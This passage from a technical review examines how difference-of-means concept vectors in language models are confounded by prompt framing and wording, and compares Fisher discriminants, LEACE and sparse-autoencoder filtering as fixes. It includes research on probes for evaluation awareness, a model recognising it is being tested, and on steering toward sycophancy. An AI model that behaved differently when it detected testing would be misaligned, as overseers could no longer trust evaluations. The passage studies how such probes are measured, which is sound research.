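Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) report what may be an effect of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A and B, and randomised which letter marked the positive answer so that neither was more common among the positives. Yet across 40 datasets, steering often worked much better when the positive answer had one particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". The favoured option differed between datasets. Balancing the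 letters removed their own contribution to the vector, but the vector's effect still depended on them. The experiment doesn't show whether this dependence comes from the vector or from how the model responds to steering.

Small sets of similar pairs remain common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, and argues that this matching makes the vector unlikely to capture unrelated features. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, all formatted with the same template. Matching controls for the properties that the experimenter matched, but not for the wording that distinguishes the two sides.

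### One concept in 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much that wording matters for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by subtracting the mean hidden state for prompts that read like ordinary use from the mean for prompts that announce a test.

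Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use. One announcement describes a trial that human supervisors are watching live, and others concern a benchmark or a leaderboard. The descriptions of ordinary use include a private chat, an application's request to a production system and an agent halfway through a job. Pairing each announcement with each description gives 36 pairs of framings. Noël put exactly the same task text inside every framing, so the task text could not cause any difference between the resulting vectors.

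In ten open-weight models from four families, two vectors built with the same framing from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Two vectors built with different framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, even though they were supposed to represent the same concept. Near-perfect split-half agreement therefore did not show that a vector's direction was independent of the framing.

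The task text is the same in both groups, so it cancels, and a single task is enough to recover a framing's vector with a cosine of 0.99. The framing text appears in every example in one group and in none in the other, so all of it stays. This explains why Noël found that the choice of framing accounted for about 71% of the variance in the vectors, with 39.9% from the announcement and 31.5% from the description of ordinary use. Another 27.3% was common to all framings.

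The comparison between framings includes pairs of vectors that share an announcement or a description. Judging from the variance shares, two vectors that share neither would have a cosine of only about 0.27. The result also doesn't depend on averaging the hidden states over all tokens, which might let a long framing dominate because it has more words. With the last token alone, the cosines were 0.98 within a framing and 0.35 between framings.

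The framing also affected the conclusions researchers draw from such vectors. Researchers usually score a model by how far the vector's AUROC is from 0.5, at the layer where that distance is largest. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing. It was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15. Three framings with the same announcement gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations lie between −0.99 and +0.94.

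Correlations over four models are unreliable, so Noël checked whether these were just noise by re-estimating each framing's trend on separate halves of the test prompts. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, so the slopes depended substantially on the framing and not just on which prompts were in the test set.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A reliability coefficient for ranking the models, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.018 with one framing. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

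Some of these numbers depend on the study's design. The analysis of scores rests mainly on the four Qwen2.5 models. In two other families, the model's share of the variance was 3.2% and 13.1%, still small but not negligible. The figure of 0.9995 reflects identical task text. In another researcher's published contrastive set, where the texts vary, the halves agreed at 0.93 and a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14. Noël also wrote all the framings, so the share of variance they explain depends on how different Noël made them.

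Noël claims that a vector from one framing mostly reflects that framing, not that models fail to represent being tested. A leaderboard and a supervised trial are different situations, so it may be right that their vectors should differ. In that case, "being evaluated" is several concepts, and a researcher who uses one framing has measured one of them without knowing which.

### Surface-form and permuted-label controls

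A vector with a large unwanted component can still score well if the test sentences have the same imbalance as the examples. To check for this, Noël trained a classifier using only word counts from the 400 test prompts. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. The prompts labelled as tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so words such as "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated a real request. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

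With 725 word features and only 400 prompts, a classifier might find patterns that arose by chance. Noël therefore shuffled the labels and trained it again. The average AUROC fell to 0.515, close to chance, which suggests the word differences are real. The classifier learned from labels in the test set and the concept vectors did not, so comparing their scores doesn't prove that word counts work better. But any vector that responds to prompt format would separate these prompts, so a high score on them is weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

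Shuffling can also test the vector itself. Noël took a published set of 204 contrastive pairs, reversed the sign of each pair's difference at random, and averaged the results. This removes the systematic link to the concept but keeps the rest of the procedure. Across four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless vectors averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The unshuffled vector scored two standard deviations above the meaningless ones for one model in one format and for two other models in the other format, but for no model in both.

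This baseline is unusually high because the scoring rule picks the best of 24 to 36 layers and counts a reversed ranking as a success. A projection with a fixed layer and sign is less likely to score well by chance, but testing for this is still worthwhile because it takes little compute. The test shuffles the labels of the example sentences, rebuilds the vector, scores the test sentences, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the real vector's AUROC falls within the range of the shuffled scores, it is not evidence that the vector tracks the concept.

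Passing this check rules out chance, but not a systematic difference other than the concept. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the exclamation marks as well as their link to the concept, so the vector v + 0.6u from the worked example would pass easily.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used a stronger surface control than word counts. It represented each text as the average of its static word vectors, which ignores word order and context, and then computed differences of means as other researchers had done with language models. The held-out AUROC was 0.85 to 0.88 for separating sentences describing pain from controls such as fear and sadness, and 0.84 to 0.88 for twelve emotions in stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion. Banning the obvious keywords therefore still leaves information about the emotion in the other words.

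This undermines the inference that a language model must have worked out what the character feels. It matters less for scoring texts, because words that tend to accompany pain are evidence of pain. But an average of word vectors gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score, so a test that this baseline passes can't show that a concept vector does any better.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) proposes comparing a trained classifier's vector with a deliberately wrong one, trained to detect features that accompany the concept but aren't necessary to it. If the wrong vector does about as well on a test set as the real one, the test can't distinguish the concept from those features.

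### Matching and varying the examples

Based on the formula, the experimenter can remove an unwanted term by choosing examples so that a property is equally common in both groups, or varies so widely that no single version of it contributes much.

It is easy to match the two sets of examples on the wrong property. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained logistic classifiers on hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. The two groups had closely matched lengths, but the classifier was responding to their format. It labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests after Devbunova rewrote them as benchmark-style questions. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

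Devbunova then included tests and user requests in both benchmark and casual formats. After training on all four kinds of text, the classifier's error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and it recognised every casual test, having recognised none before. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on only one model, and the casual "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. All the user requests also came from one collection and the tests from others, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that collection.

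To cross a difference of means with a feature, we compute one difference from the sentences with the feature and another from those without it, then average the two. In the worked example both differences equal v, so their average does too, even though the feature is still more common among the positives. This method requires a label for the feature on every sentence and enough positive and negative sentences both with and without the feature, so it can't work if every positive sentence has the feature and no negative one does.

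Varying the templates requires many different ways of expressing the concept, but it doesn't require naming the unwanted property. The variance shares that Noël reports allow a rough estimate of how many ways are needed. If the parts specific to each framing are independent of one another, a vector from one announcement and one description would have a cosine of 0.53 with the direction common to all framings. Averaging six of each would raise the cosine to 0.83, and reaching 0.95 would take about 24 of each. These numbers apply only to framings as varied as Noël's, and averaging would keep anything besides the concept that all the framings share.

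### Projecting out known directions

If the unwanted direction is known, it can be removed after the vector exists. With û as the unit vector along that direction, the corrected concept vector is

d′ = d − (d·û)·û

In the worked example, this turns v + 0.6u back into v. Projecting û out of the concept vector alone gives the same dot product as projecting it out of the embeddings too, so the embeddings can stay as they are.

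Estimating û accurately is the hard part. Suppose the experimenter compares sentences with and without exclamation marks in the same collection. Of the sentences with one, 64% are positive, compared with 33% of those without, so the estimate is about 2u + 0.3v and includes some of the concept. Projecting it out raises the cosine with v from 0.86 to 0.99, but it overcorrects, and an exclamation mark now lowers the score by 0.30. The experimenter can avoid this by estimating û from sentences in which the concept is equally common with and without the mark.

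Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, provide the best evidence that removing labelled properties from sentence and document embeddings can help. They used LEACE, which makes the smallest linear change to the embeddings that prevents any linear classifier from recovering a given property. In one test, they used each Swiss court summary in German or Italian to search for its counterpart in the other language. Removing language from one multilingual model's embeddings raised the share of searches that ranked the counterpart first from 18% to 83%. In another test, removing information about the source of American political texts improved topic clustering for all ten embedding models they tried.

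These tests measure similarity between documents, not a concept score, and the method needs a language or source label for each document. It didn't help when English news articles came from dozens of sources with only a handful of articles each. Fan and colleagues also assume in their derivation that the unwanted property is uncorrelated with the content, and they warn that removing it can distort the content if the two are correlated. When someone is correcting a concept vector, the property usually is correlated with the concept, because the correlation is what makes it a problem. If the two coincide perfectly in the examples, erasing the property erases the whole difference of means.

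The removed property may also remain in a nonlinear form. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that both simple projection and LEACE can leave information in the covariance, where a quadratic classifier can still detect it. This matters less for a projection score, which is linear, than for a more flexible classifier.

Labels are often missing. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tested three substitutes on six corpora. The first removes the direction of greatest spread. The second clusters the embeddings and uses the clusters as labels for LEACE. The third uses directions from a sparse autoencoder, which the next part explains.

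For Swiss court summaries in three languages, the clusters worked as well as the true labels. Using either lowered the AUROC for recovering the language from a small multilingual model's embeddings from 0.999 to 0.577. For American Supreme Court summaries embedded with a different model, MiniLM, the clusters barely matched the source. Using them lowered the AUROC for recovering the source only from 0.986 to 0.950, compared with 0.611 for the true labels.

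These substitutes assume that the unwanted property dominates the spread of the embeddings. They provide no way to determine whether a dominant direction is a nuisance or the concept. For example, in a collection of very happy and very angry letters, the direction of greatest spread might be sentiment.

One way to protect the concept is to find the dominant directions in texts that don't contain it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used a procedure that Sofroniew and colleagues developed for emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The examples were 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, so every topic was equally common for every emotion. Hollowell then took hidden states from 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that explained half of their variance,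 and projected these out of the emotion vectors. In Gemma 2 27B, this removed 18% of the variance in the vectors.

This cleaning method needs a set of neutral texts but no list of unwanted properties. It can miss properties that vary between the emotion stories but not between the dialogues, such as how much physical action a scene contains. It doesn't remove differences in vocabulary either, since the word-vector baselines still separated pain and emotion well after Barenholtz applied the same cleaning to them.

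### Filtering through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The amount of each direction is called a latent, and people can often name what makes a latent active. If one latent is active for praise and another for exclamation marks, it seems possible to keep the first and discard the second.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to do this automatically. For each latent, they computed the absolute difference between its averages in the positive and negative groups, and divided it by the sum of the two variances. They multiplied the k latents with the highest ratios by a factor m between 10 and 100, rebuilt the hidden states, and computed the difference of means again.

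They describe this as filtering noise, but it doesn't actually remove anything. Because they also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the new vector works out as

d′ = d + (m − 1)·Σⱼ (āⱼ⁺ − āⱼ⁻)·wⱼ

where the sum covers the selected latents, āⱼ is a latent's average in each group and wⱼ is its direction. The original vector is still there in full, and the method adds a heavily weighted copy of the selected part.

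They tested the vectors by steering. For each of six concepts, they asked a model 50 questions, and another model judged whether each answer showed the intended behaviour. The table shows by how many percentage points steering with the difference-of-means vector changed the share of successful answers, relative to the unsteered model.

| Concept | Llama 3.1 8B, plain | Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoder | Gemma 2 2B, plain | Gemma 2 2B, with autoencoder |
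|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Willingness to accept modification | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The method helped with all six concepts on Llama, by 2 to 16 points, while the changes on Gemma ranged from −2 to +4. With 50 questions, each answer is worth two points, so only the gain for political speech is large. Zhao and colleagues tried up to seven values of k and five of m on Llama, along with many steering strengths. If they used the same 50 questions to choose among these settings, the gains are somewhat too high.

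In a further test with trained classifiers on three concepts, they amplified the latents they had not selected. This usually made steering worse, which suggests that the selection picks out something useful, but in some cases it made no difference.

The method's main weakness is that it selects latents using the same labels that define the concept vector. It can give less weight to loosely associated features, since a latent for exclamation marks that is active in 70% of positives and 40% of negatives would rank below one that is active in every positive and no negative. But if a phrase appears in every positive text and no negative one, the latent for that phrase separates the groups perfectly and gets the same boost as the concept. The method needs labelled examples and an autoencoder already trained for the same model and layer. To remove a systematic difference, someone would also have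 to inspect the latents and decide which belong to the concept.

Successful steering doesn't show that projection scores would improve, and results on embeddings give little reason to prefer autoencoders over simpler tools. Kiepura and colleagues compared removing 32 autoencoder directions with removing about 20 principal components, which altered the embeddings by the same amount. Removing the principal components left less of the unwanted property on average in all six comparisons, although one difference was within the margin of error. It preserved the useful content worse in three comparisons, about equally well in two and better in one. Autoencoder directions picked at random did nearly as well as the carefully chosen ones.

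## The direction between the means and the direction that best separates the classes

With unlimited, perfectly matched examples, the difference of means, δ, is exactly the shift in embeddings when the concept changes. Projecting onto δ can still predict the labels poorly. A score separates two groups well if the gap between their average scores is large compared with the spread of scores within each group, but δ is calculated from the class means alone, without using the spread.

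### Separation, and the largest separation possible

For any direction w, the average positive sentence outscores the average negative one by w·δ, or wᵀδ in matrix notation. If both classes have the within-class covariance Σ, the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. The separation is the gap measured in standard deviations:

separation = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

Lengthening w multiplies the top and the bottom equally, so only its direction matters. For Gaussian classes, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2). This is the earlier AUROC formula without the assumption that embeddings spread equally in every direction. Putting δ in place of w gives the separation that the projection score achieves:

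‖δ‖² / √(δᵀΣδ)

The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, is the direction with the largest separation, which is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). This follows because wᵀδ is the dot product of Σ^½w and Σ^(−½)δ, so it can't exceed the product of their lengths, √(wᵀΣw) and √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Dividing wᵀδ by √(wᵀΣw) gives the separation, which is therefore at most √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The separation reaches this limit when the two vectors are parallel, which means that w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ.

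Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates and the class means differ by 1 on each, so δ = (1, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 9 and the second has variance 1.

| Direction | Unit vector | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.11, 0.99) | 1.05 | 0.77 |

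The difference of means weights both coordinates equally, although the first is three times as noisy as the second. Ignoring the first coordinate would give a better score. The Fisher discriminant keeps the first coordinate at a ninth of its weight because it still carries a little information.

The two directions are the same when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ can change only its length. This holds for every δ if the embeddings spread equally in all directions, the condition in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). It can also hold when the spread is very unequal. If the classes in the example differed only on the second coordinate, the noise on the first would not affect the projection score.

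By the Kantorovich inequality, if the variance of the embeddings in any direction is at most κ times the variance in any other, the difference of means achieves at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the maximum separation. For κ = 9 this bound is 0.6, so the example above is the worst case for its variances. For κ = 100 it is about 0.2.

### Patterns and filters

The Fisher discriminant can also use a coordinate whose mean is the same in both classes. Suppose the first coordinate rises with sentiment but also varies with formality, while the second varies only with formality. Positive and negative sentences are equally formal on average, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

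Projecting onto δ uses only the first coordinate and gives a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8), so projecting onto it subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first. This removes most of the formality from the first coordinate and reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6, so the separation rises to 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88.

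In a 2014 brain-imaging paper on how to interpret classifier weights, Stefan Haufe and colleagues called the displacement a pattern, here (1, 0), and the readout a filter, here (1, −0.8). Mistaking the filter for the pattern would lead to the false conclusion that positive sentences in this example are less formal than negative ones. Conversely, computing the projection score uses the pattern as a filter. This doesn't misrepresent the concept, but it makes the score noisier than it needs to be.

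The covariance matrix converts one into the other. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of all the embeddings gives, for each coordinate, its covariance with the filter's score, and so the pattern that goes with that score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write this out for the Fisher discriminant. If π is the share of positive examples, the result is

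(1 + π(1 − π)·δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)·δ

The bracket is just a number, so the pattern that belongs to the best filter is exactly the difference of means.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of direction on image classifiers. The researchers added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness on X-rays of hands, and built a set of synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. They could then measure how the network's internal response to the same image differed with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of one network, and for all three sets of images, the difference of means was closer to the direction of that change than the weights of a linear classifier were, although the classifier's weights separated the images better.

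Part of the first result follows from how they measured the true change. They used the difference between two responses to one image, and a difference of means estimates the average of such differences. Still, the experiment shows that the direction that best describes a concept can be worse than another at detecting it. Pahde and colleagues also note that stretching a coordinate doesn't make the pattern less accurate, because the concept's true step stretches by the same factor. The projection score still changes, as the example with rescaled sentence length showed.

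A filter can also reduce the leakage from a systematic difference. In the example with exclamation marks, the difference of means was v + 0.6u, and a mark moved the score 1.2 times as far as the concept did. Only some sentences in each group have a mark, so the embeddings have a within-class variance of about 0.9 along u. If their within-class variance along v is 0.1, the Fisher discriminant is proportional to v + 0.07u, and a mark moves the score only 0.13 times as far as the concept does.

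This works only because the marks vary within each group. If a phrase occurs in every positive example and no negative one, it doesn't vary within either group, so adjusting for the covariance increases its weight.

### Every useful linear predictor has a positive dot product with δ

A filter can point far from δ, but the angle between them is always less than 90 degrees. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved this in a blog post for linear predictors, which give each embedding e the score β·e + α. It calls a predictor admissible if its expected loss is lower than that of the best constant score. If the loss is convex and does not rise when a positive example's score goes up or a negative example's score goes down, then β·δ is greater than zero for every admissible predictor. The usual losses for training classifiers meet both conditions.

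The proof is by contradiction. Suppose β·δ were zero or negative.

1. The average score of the positive examples would then be no higher than the overall average, and that of the negative examples no lower.
2. Replace each example's score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the expected loss.
3. Replace both class averages with the overall average. The positive examples' score goes up or stays the same and the negative examples' score goes down or stays the same, so again the loss can't increase.
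4. Every example now has the same score, so the loss is at least that of the best constant.

The original loss was at least as large, so the predictor can't have been admissible.

Conversely, any direction with a positive dot product with δ becomes admissible with a suitable scale and constant. The guarantee is therefore weak, since a direction 89 degrees away from δ qualifies.

The theorem bears on a result about hallucination, in which a language model produces false or unsupported statements. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tried to separate hallucinated from factual answers using the hidden states of three language models. When they removed the direction δ from those states, the AUROC fell to 0.499, about chance. They take this as evidence that a single shift between the means dominates the signal.

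Removing δ makes the two class means equal, and by the theorem no linear predictor can then do better than a constant. Apart from sampling error, the same drop in performance would occur for any concept in any data. This drop doesn't imply that δ alone is a good detector, and in the paper's experiments δ alone was clearly worse than a trained classifier.

EleutherAI also proved that the difference of means, δ, is the best direction in the worst case when a model relies internally on an unknown admissible predictor and someone wants to raise that predictor's output by adding a vector of fixed length to a hidden state. A step along δ raises the output of every admissible predictor, and a step in any other direction lowers the output of at least one.

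This result is about editing a hidden state, and the post leaves reading concepts from hidden states to future work. The two-coordinate example meets all the conditions of the theorem, yet projecting onto δ gave an AUROC of 0.67 when 0.77 was possible.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

The Fisher discriminant is difficult to compute because it requires the inverse of Σ. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. With only 1,000 examples, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, because examples of the same class don't differ at all along some directions. One of these directions can separate the 1,000 examples perfectly but fail to separate new ones.

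Sadeghi and Becker get round this by adding a constant λ to the variance in every direction:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula divides the component of δ along each eigenvector of Σ by s + λ, where s is the variance of the embeddings along that eigenvector. When λ is very large, all components are divided by almost the same number, so the result points in nearly the same direction as the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the higher-variance components lose weight relative to the others.

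They measure λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, τ is 5, and setting λ = τ gives a separation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for the difference of means and 1.05 for the Fisher discriminant. Adding λ only lowers the separation in this example because the covariance is known exactly. Some λ is necessary when the covariance has to be estimated.

They tried 13 values of λ, plus the difference of means, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each followed by a true or a false answer. For sentiment they used the first 120 words of restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. For both, they took the hidden state of the last token at a layer they had chosen beforehand. They computed the truthfulness directions from 2,944 answers and the sentiment directions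 from 1,000 reviews, then tested each set of directions on about as many new examples.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the scores separated the classes best when λ was at or near τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The plain difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Picking the best λ could have inflated the adjusted directions' AUROC, but it was still 0.957 to 0.983 when Sadeghi and Becker chose λ on one held-out set and measured the AUROC on another. Directions at the adjusted end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, or angles of 63 to 76 degrees.

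Gemma had the lowest scores for the difference of means, 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. If the classes are roughly Gaussian, the separation for truthfulness was about 0.34, compared with 2.6 for the best direction in the family. By the limit given earlier, a loss this large is possible only if the hidden states vary more than 200 times as much in some directions as in others or if the computed δ is badly wrong, and both may be true of Gemma.

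The ranking was reversed for changing what a model does. Sadeghi and Becker added each direction to the hidden states and compared the effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The direction at λ = τ shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Even in Gemma, where projecting onto δ hardly detected true answers, adding δ made them more likely. These results fit the distinction between pattern and filter and EleutherAI's result about editing. The contrast was less stable for sentiment and depended heavily on whether Sadeghi and Becker computed the direction from full reviews or from the shorter prompts they used for steering.

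Lee, Seo and Lim found a similar gap with a partly different set of models. They used three datasets, again including TruthfulQA, each with 4,135 to 20,000 labelled examples. They also took the hidden state of the last token. The table shows averages over nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference of means | 0.834 |
| Fisher discriminant with a stabilised covariance | 0.920 |
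| Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.952 |

The penalised classifier scored 0.09 to 0.16 higher than the plain projection in all nine combinations. Adjusting for the covariance closed about 73% of the gap between the projection and the best classifier.

Their data also provide a check on the AUROC formula. For the reported separations along δ of 1.2 to 1.6, the formula gives AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87. The measured values ran from 0.802 to 0.873, although statistical tests rejected a Gaussian distribution for both classes in every combination.

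Too much adjustment can make the classifier worse. When Lee, Seo and Lim first transformed the hidden states to have equal variance in every direction, the penalised classifier's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, below that of the plain projection. They attribute this to directions with very little variance. Such small variances are hard to estimate reliably, and dividing by them magnifies noise.

### Why AxBench found no gap

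In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the difference of means detected concepts about as well as a trained linear classifier, which is surprising given the gaps in the other two studies. They compared a dozen ways of detecting 500 concepts in the hidden states of two Gemma 2 models. The difference of means had the highest average AUROC, at 0.942, but the classifier's 0.940 was not significantly lower. In one of the four layers tested, the classifier was ahead by 0.942 to 0.921.

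| | Sadeghi and Becker | Lee, Seo and Lim | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Truthfulness, sentiment | Hallucination | 500, many tied to particular words |
| Examples for building each vector | 1,000 or 2,944 | About 3,300 to 16,000 | 144 |
| Hidden states | Last token | Last token | All tokens |
| Difference of means, AUROC | 0.60–0.89 | 0.80–0.87 | 0.94 |
| Best alternative linear direction, AUROC | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94 |

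The concepts in AxBench are probably easier to detect. Wu and colleagues took them from an automatically labelled list, which they say leans towards individual words and misses abstract ideas. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.914. When a concept has its own vocabulary, the class means are likely to be far apart relative to the spread, and even a poor filter will work well. True and false answers to the same question often share most of their words, so their means are closer together.

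The way Wu and colleagues made the examples may have widened the gap further. GPT-4o mini generated the texts that contained a concept and the Gemma model under study generated those that didn't, so the difference of means could include a difference between the two models' writing. The test set partly controls for this, because GPT-4o mini also generated some of its negative texts, which use a related word in an unrelated sense.

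Pooling, which turns the hidden states of many tokens into one score per text, could matter just as much. Wu and colleagues computed both class means over all tokens. If they also averaged the token scores within each text, much of the noise from individual words would cancel out.

In the example with variances of 9 and 1, suppose the noise on the first coordinate is independent from token to token, while the noise on the second is the same throughout a text. Averaging over nine tokens then reduces the first variance from 9 to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The two variances are now equal, so the difference of means is the direction that best separates the classes.

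The paper is inconsistent about whether this happened. Its task description defines each text's score as the maximum over its tokens, but its results section uses the mean. Sadeghi and Becker tried both on their own data. Taking the maximum lowered the AUROC in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10, but they had fitted the direction only to last tokens. Averaging the hidden states and recomputing the direction changed the AUROC by −0.016 to +0.015. These figures are for the best direction in the family, so they don't measure how much averaging would help the plain difference of means.

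The small sample in AxBench favours the difference of means. A classifier has to learn thousands of weights from 144 texts, and the split-half comparisons for English, Hausa and Yoruba showed that its weights are less reproducible than a difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker had 7 to 20 times as many examples for estimating the covariance. Their adjusted directions also differ from the AxBench classifier, and an adjusted direction with a well-chosen λ might have outperformed that classifier even on 144 texts.

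Running the whole family of directions on AxBench's texts, using both the last token and the average over tokens, would help distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, AxBench is good evidence for using a plain difference of means on concepts with distinctive vocabulary and few examples. It is weaker evidence for using it on a concept such as truthfulness, where the two direct tests favour adjusting for the covariance.

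### Coordinates with very large variance

The models also differ. AxBench used Gemma 2, while Sadeghi and Becker's worst results came from Gemma 3, in which a single coordinate of the hidden states is known to hold a large share of their variance.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026) encountered this in *Don't Ask* when they built vectors for states such as happy versus sad and focused versus distracted. They had each of eight models answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposed instructions, for example to adopt a happy or a sad tone, and subtracted one mean hidden state from the other. In the Gemma 3 models, the plain difference of means failed to separate new happy and sad texts over whole ranges of layers, or ranked them in reverse. The vector for interested versus bored had a similar problem in Qwen 2.5 7B.

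A reversed ranking can't come from the covariance alone, because the gap between the class means along the true δ is ‖δ‖², which is never negative. The computed difference must have been wrong for the new texts, either because of sampling error or because those texts were of a different kind from the answers used to build the vector.

A single noisy coordinate can dominate the difference of means. Suppose one coordinate has a within-class standard deviation of 50 and no real difference between the classes, while another has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a real difference of 1. With 500 examples of each class, chance typically produces a difference of about 3 on the noisy coordinate, three times the real difference on the other. Projecting new texts onto the resulting direction, (3, 1), gives an AUROC of 0.50 because the noisy coordinate determines almost the entire score.

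Martorell and Bianchi solved the problem by dividing each coordinate of the difference of means by its within-class variance. In the made-up case, this changes (3, 1) to (0.0012, 4) and raises the AUROC to 0.92. With the correction, all 32 of their vectors separated the test texts in the right direction, by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations. These figures are somewhat too high because Martorell and Bianchi used the same texts to choose each vector's layer.

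Standardising the embeddings before computing the means has the same effect. If s is a coordinate's within-class standard deviation, dividing every embedding by s also divides the difference of means by s, so the coordinate's contribution to the dot product is divided by s². Dividing only the concept vector by s makes half the correction, because the contribution is divided by s once instead of twice.

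This remedy needs one variance per coordinate instead of millions of covariances, so a few dozen examples can be enough. It gives the same direction as the Fisher discriminant when the coordinates are uncorrelated within the classes, as in the example with variances of 9 and 1. It doesn't help in the formality example, where both variances were 1 and all the improvement came from the correlation. It also misses a noisy direction that is spread across many coordinates when no single coordinate has unusually high variance.

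Some models have more extreme coordinates than others. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance of hidden states on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found a much larger share in GPT-2, an older model, where one of the 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance in text embeddings. The embeddings of two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

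The direction that best separates the classes may account for almost none of the variance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a Gemma model, the direction that best separated sycophantic from other answers accounted for 0.1% of the total variance, while the largest component of the remainder accounted for 46.6%. If a concept vector included even a little of that component, it could dominate the score.

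Removing the dominant directions is riskier than rescaling them. In the comparison of text embeddings, removal raised cosine similarity's average task score from 0.32 to 0.42 for models with lopsided embeddings, but slightly lowered it for models with well-spread embeddings, because the removed directions carried useful information in those models.

To check a particular vector, an experimenter can multiply each coordinate of δ by that coordinate's within-class standard deviation. If a few of the products are much larger than the rest, those coordinates largely determine the ranking, and rescaling is worth trying. The standard deviations come from one collection of texts, though, and may differ in another.

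Large coordinates can also distort the cosine between two concept vectors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares directions for safety in a language model and in a model derived from it. For one pair, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data was used, so the study relies on cosines computed after rescaling.

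Weighting the cosine by the covariance gives a more informative comparison:

wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

This is the correlation between the scores of the same texts along the vectors w and u. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a truth classifier trained on one kind of statement worked on another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. We would expect a close relationship from the separation formula, because a direction's separation equals the maximum separation multiplied by the within-class correlation between its scores and those of the Fisher discriminant. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, that correlation is 0.6, while the plain cosine between the two directions is 0.78.

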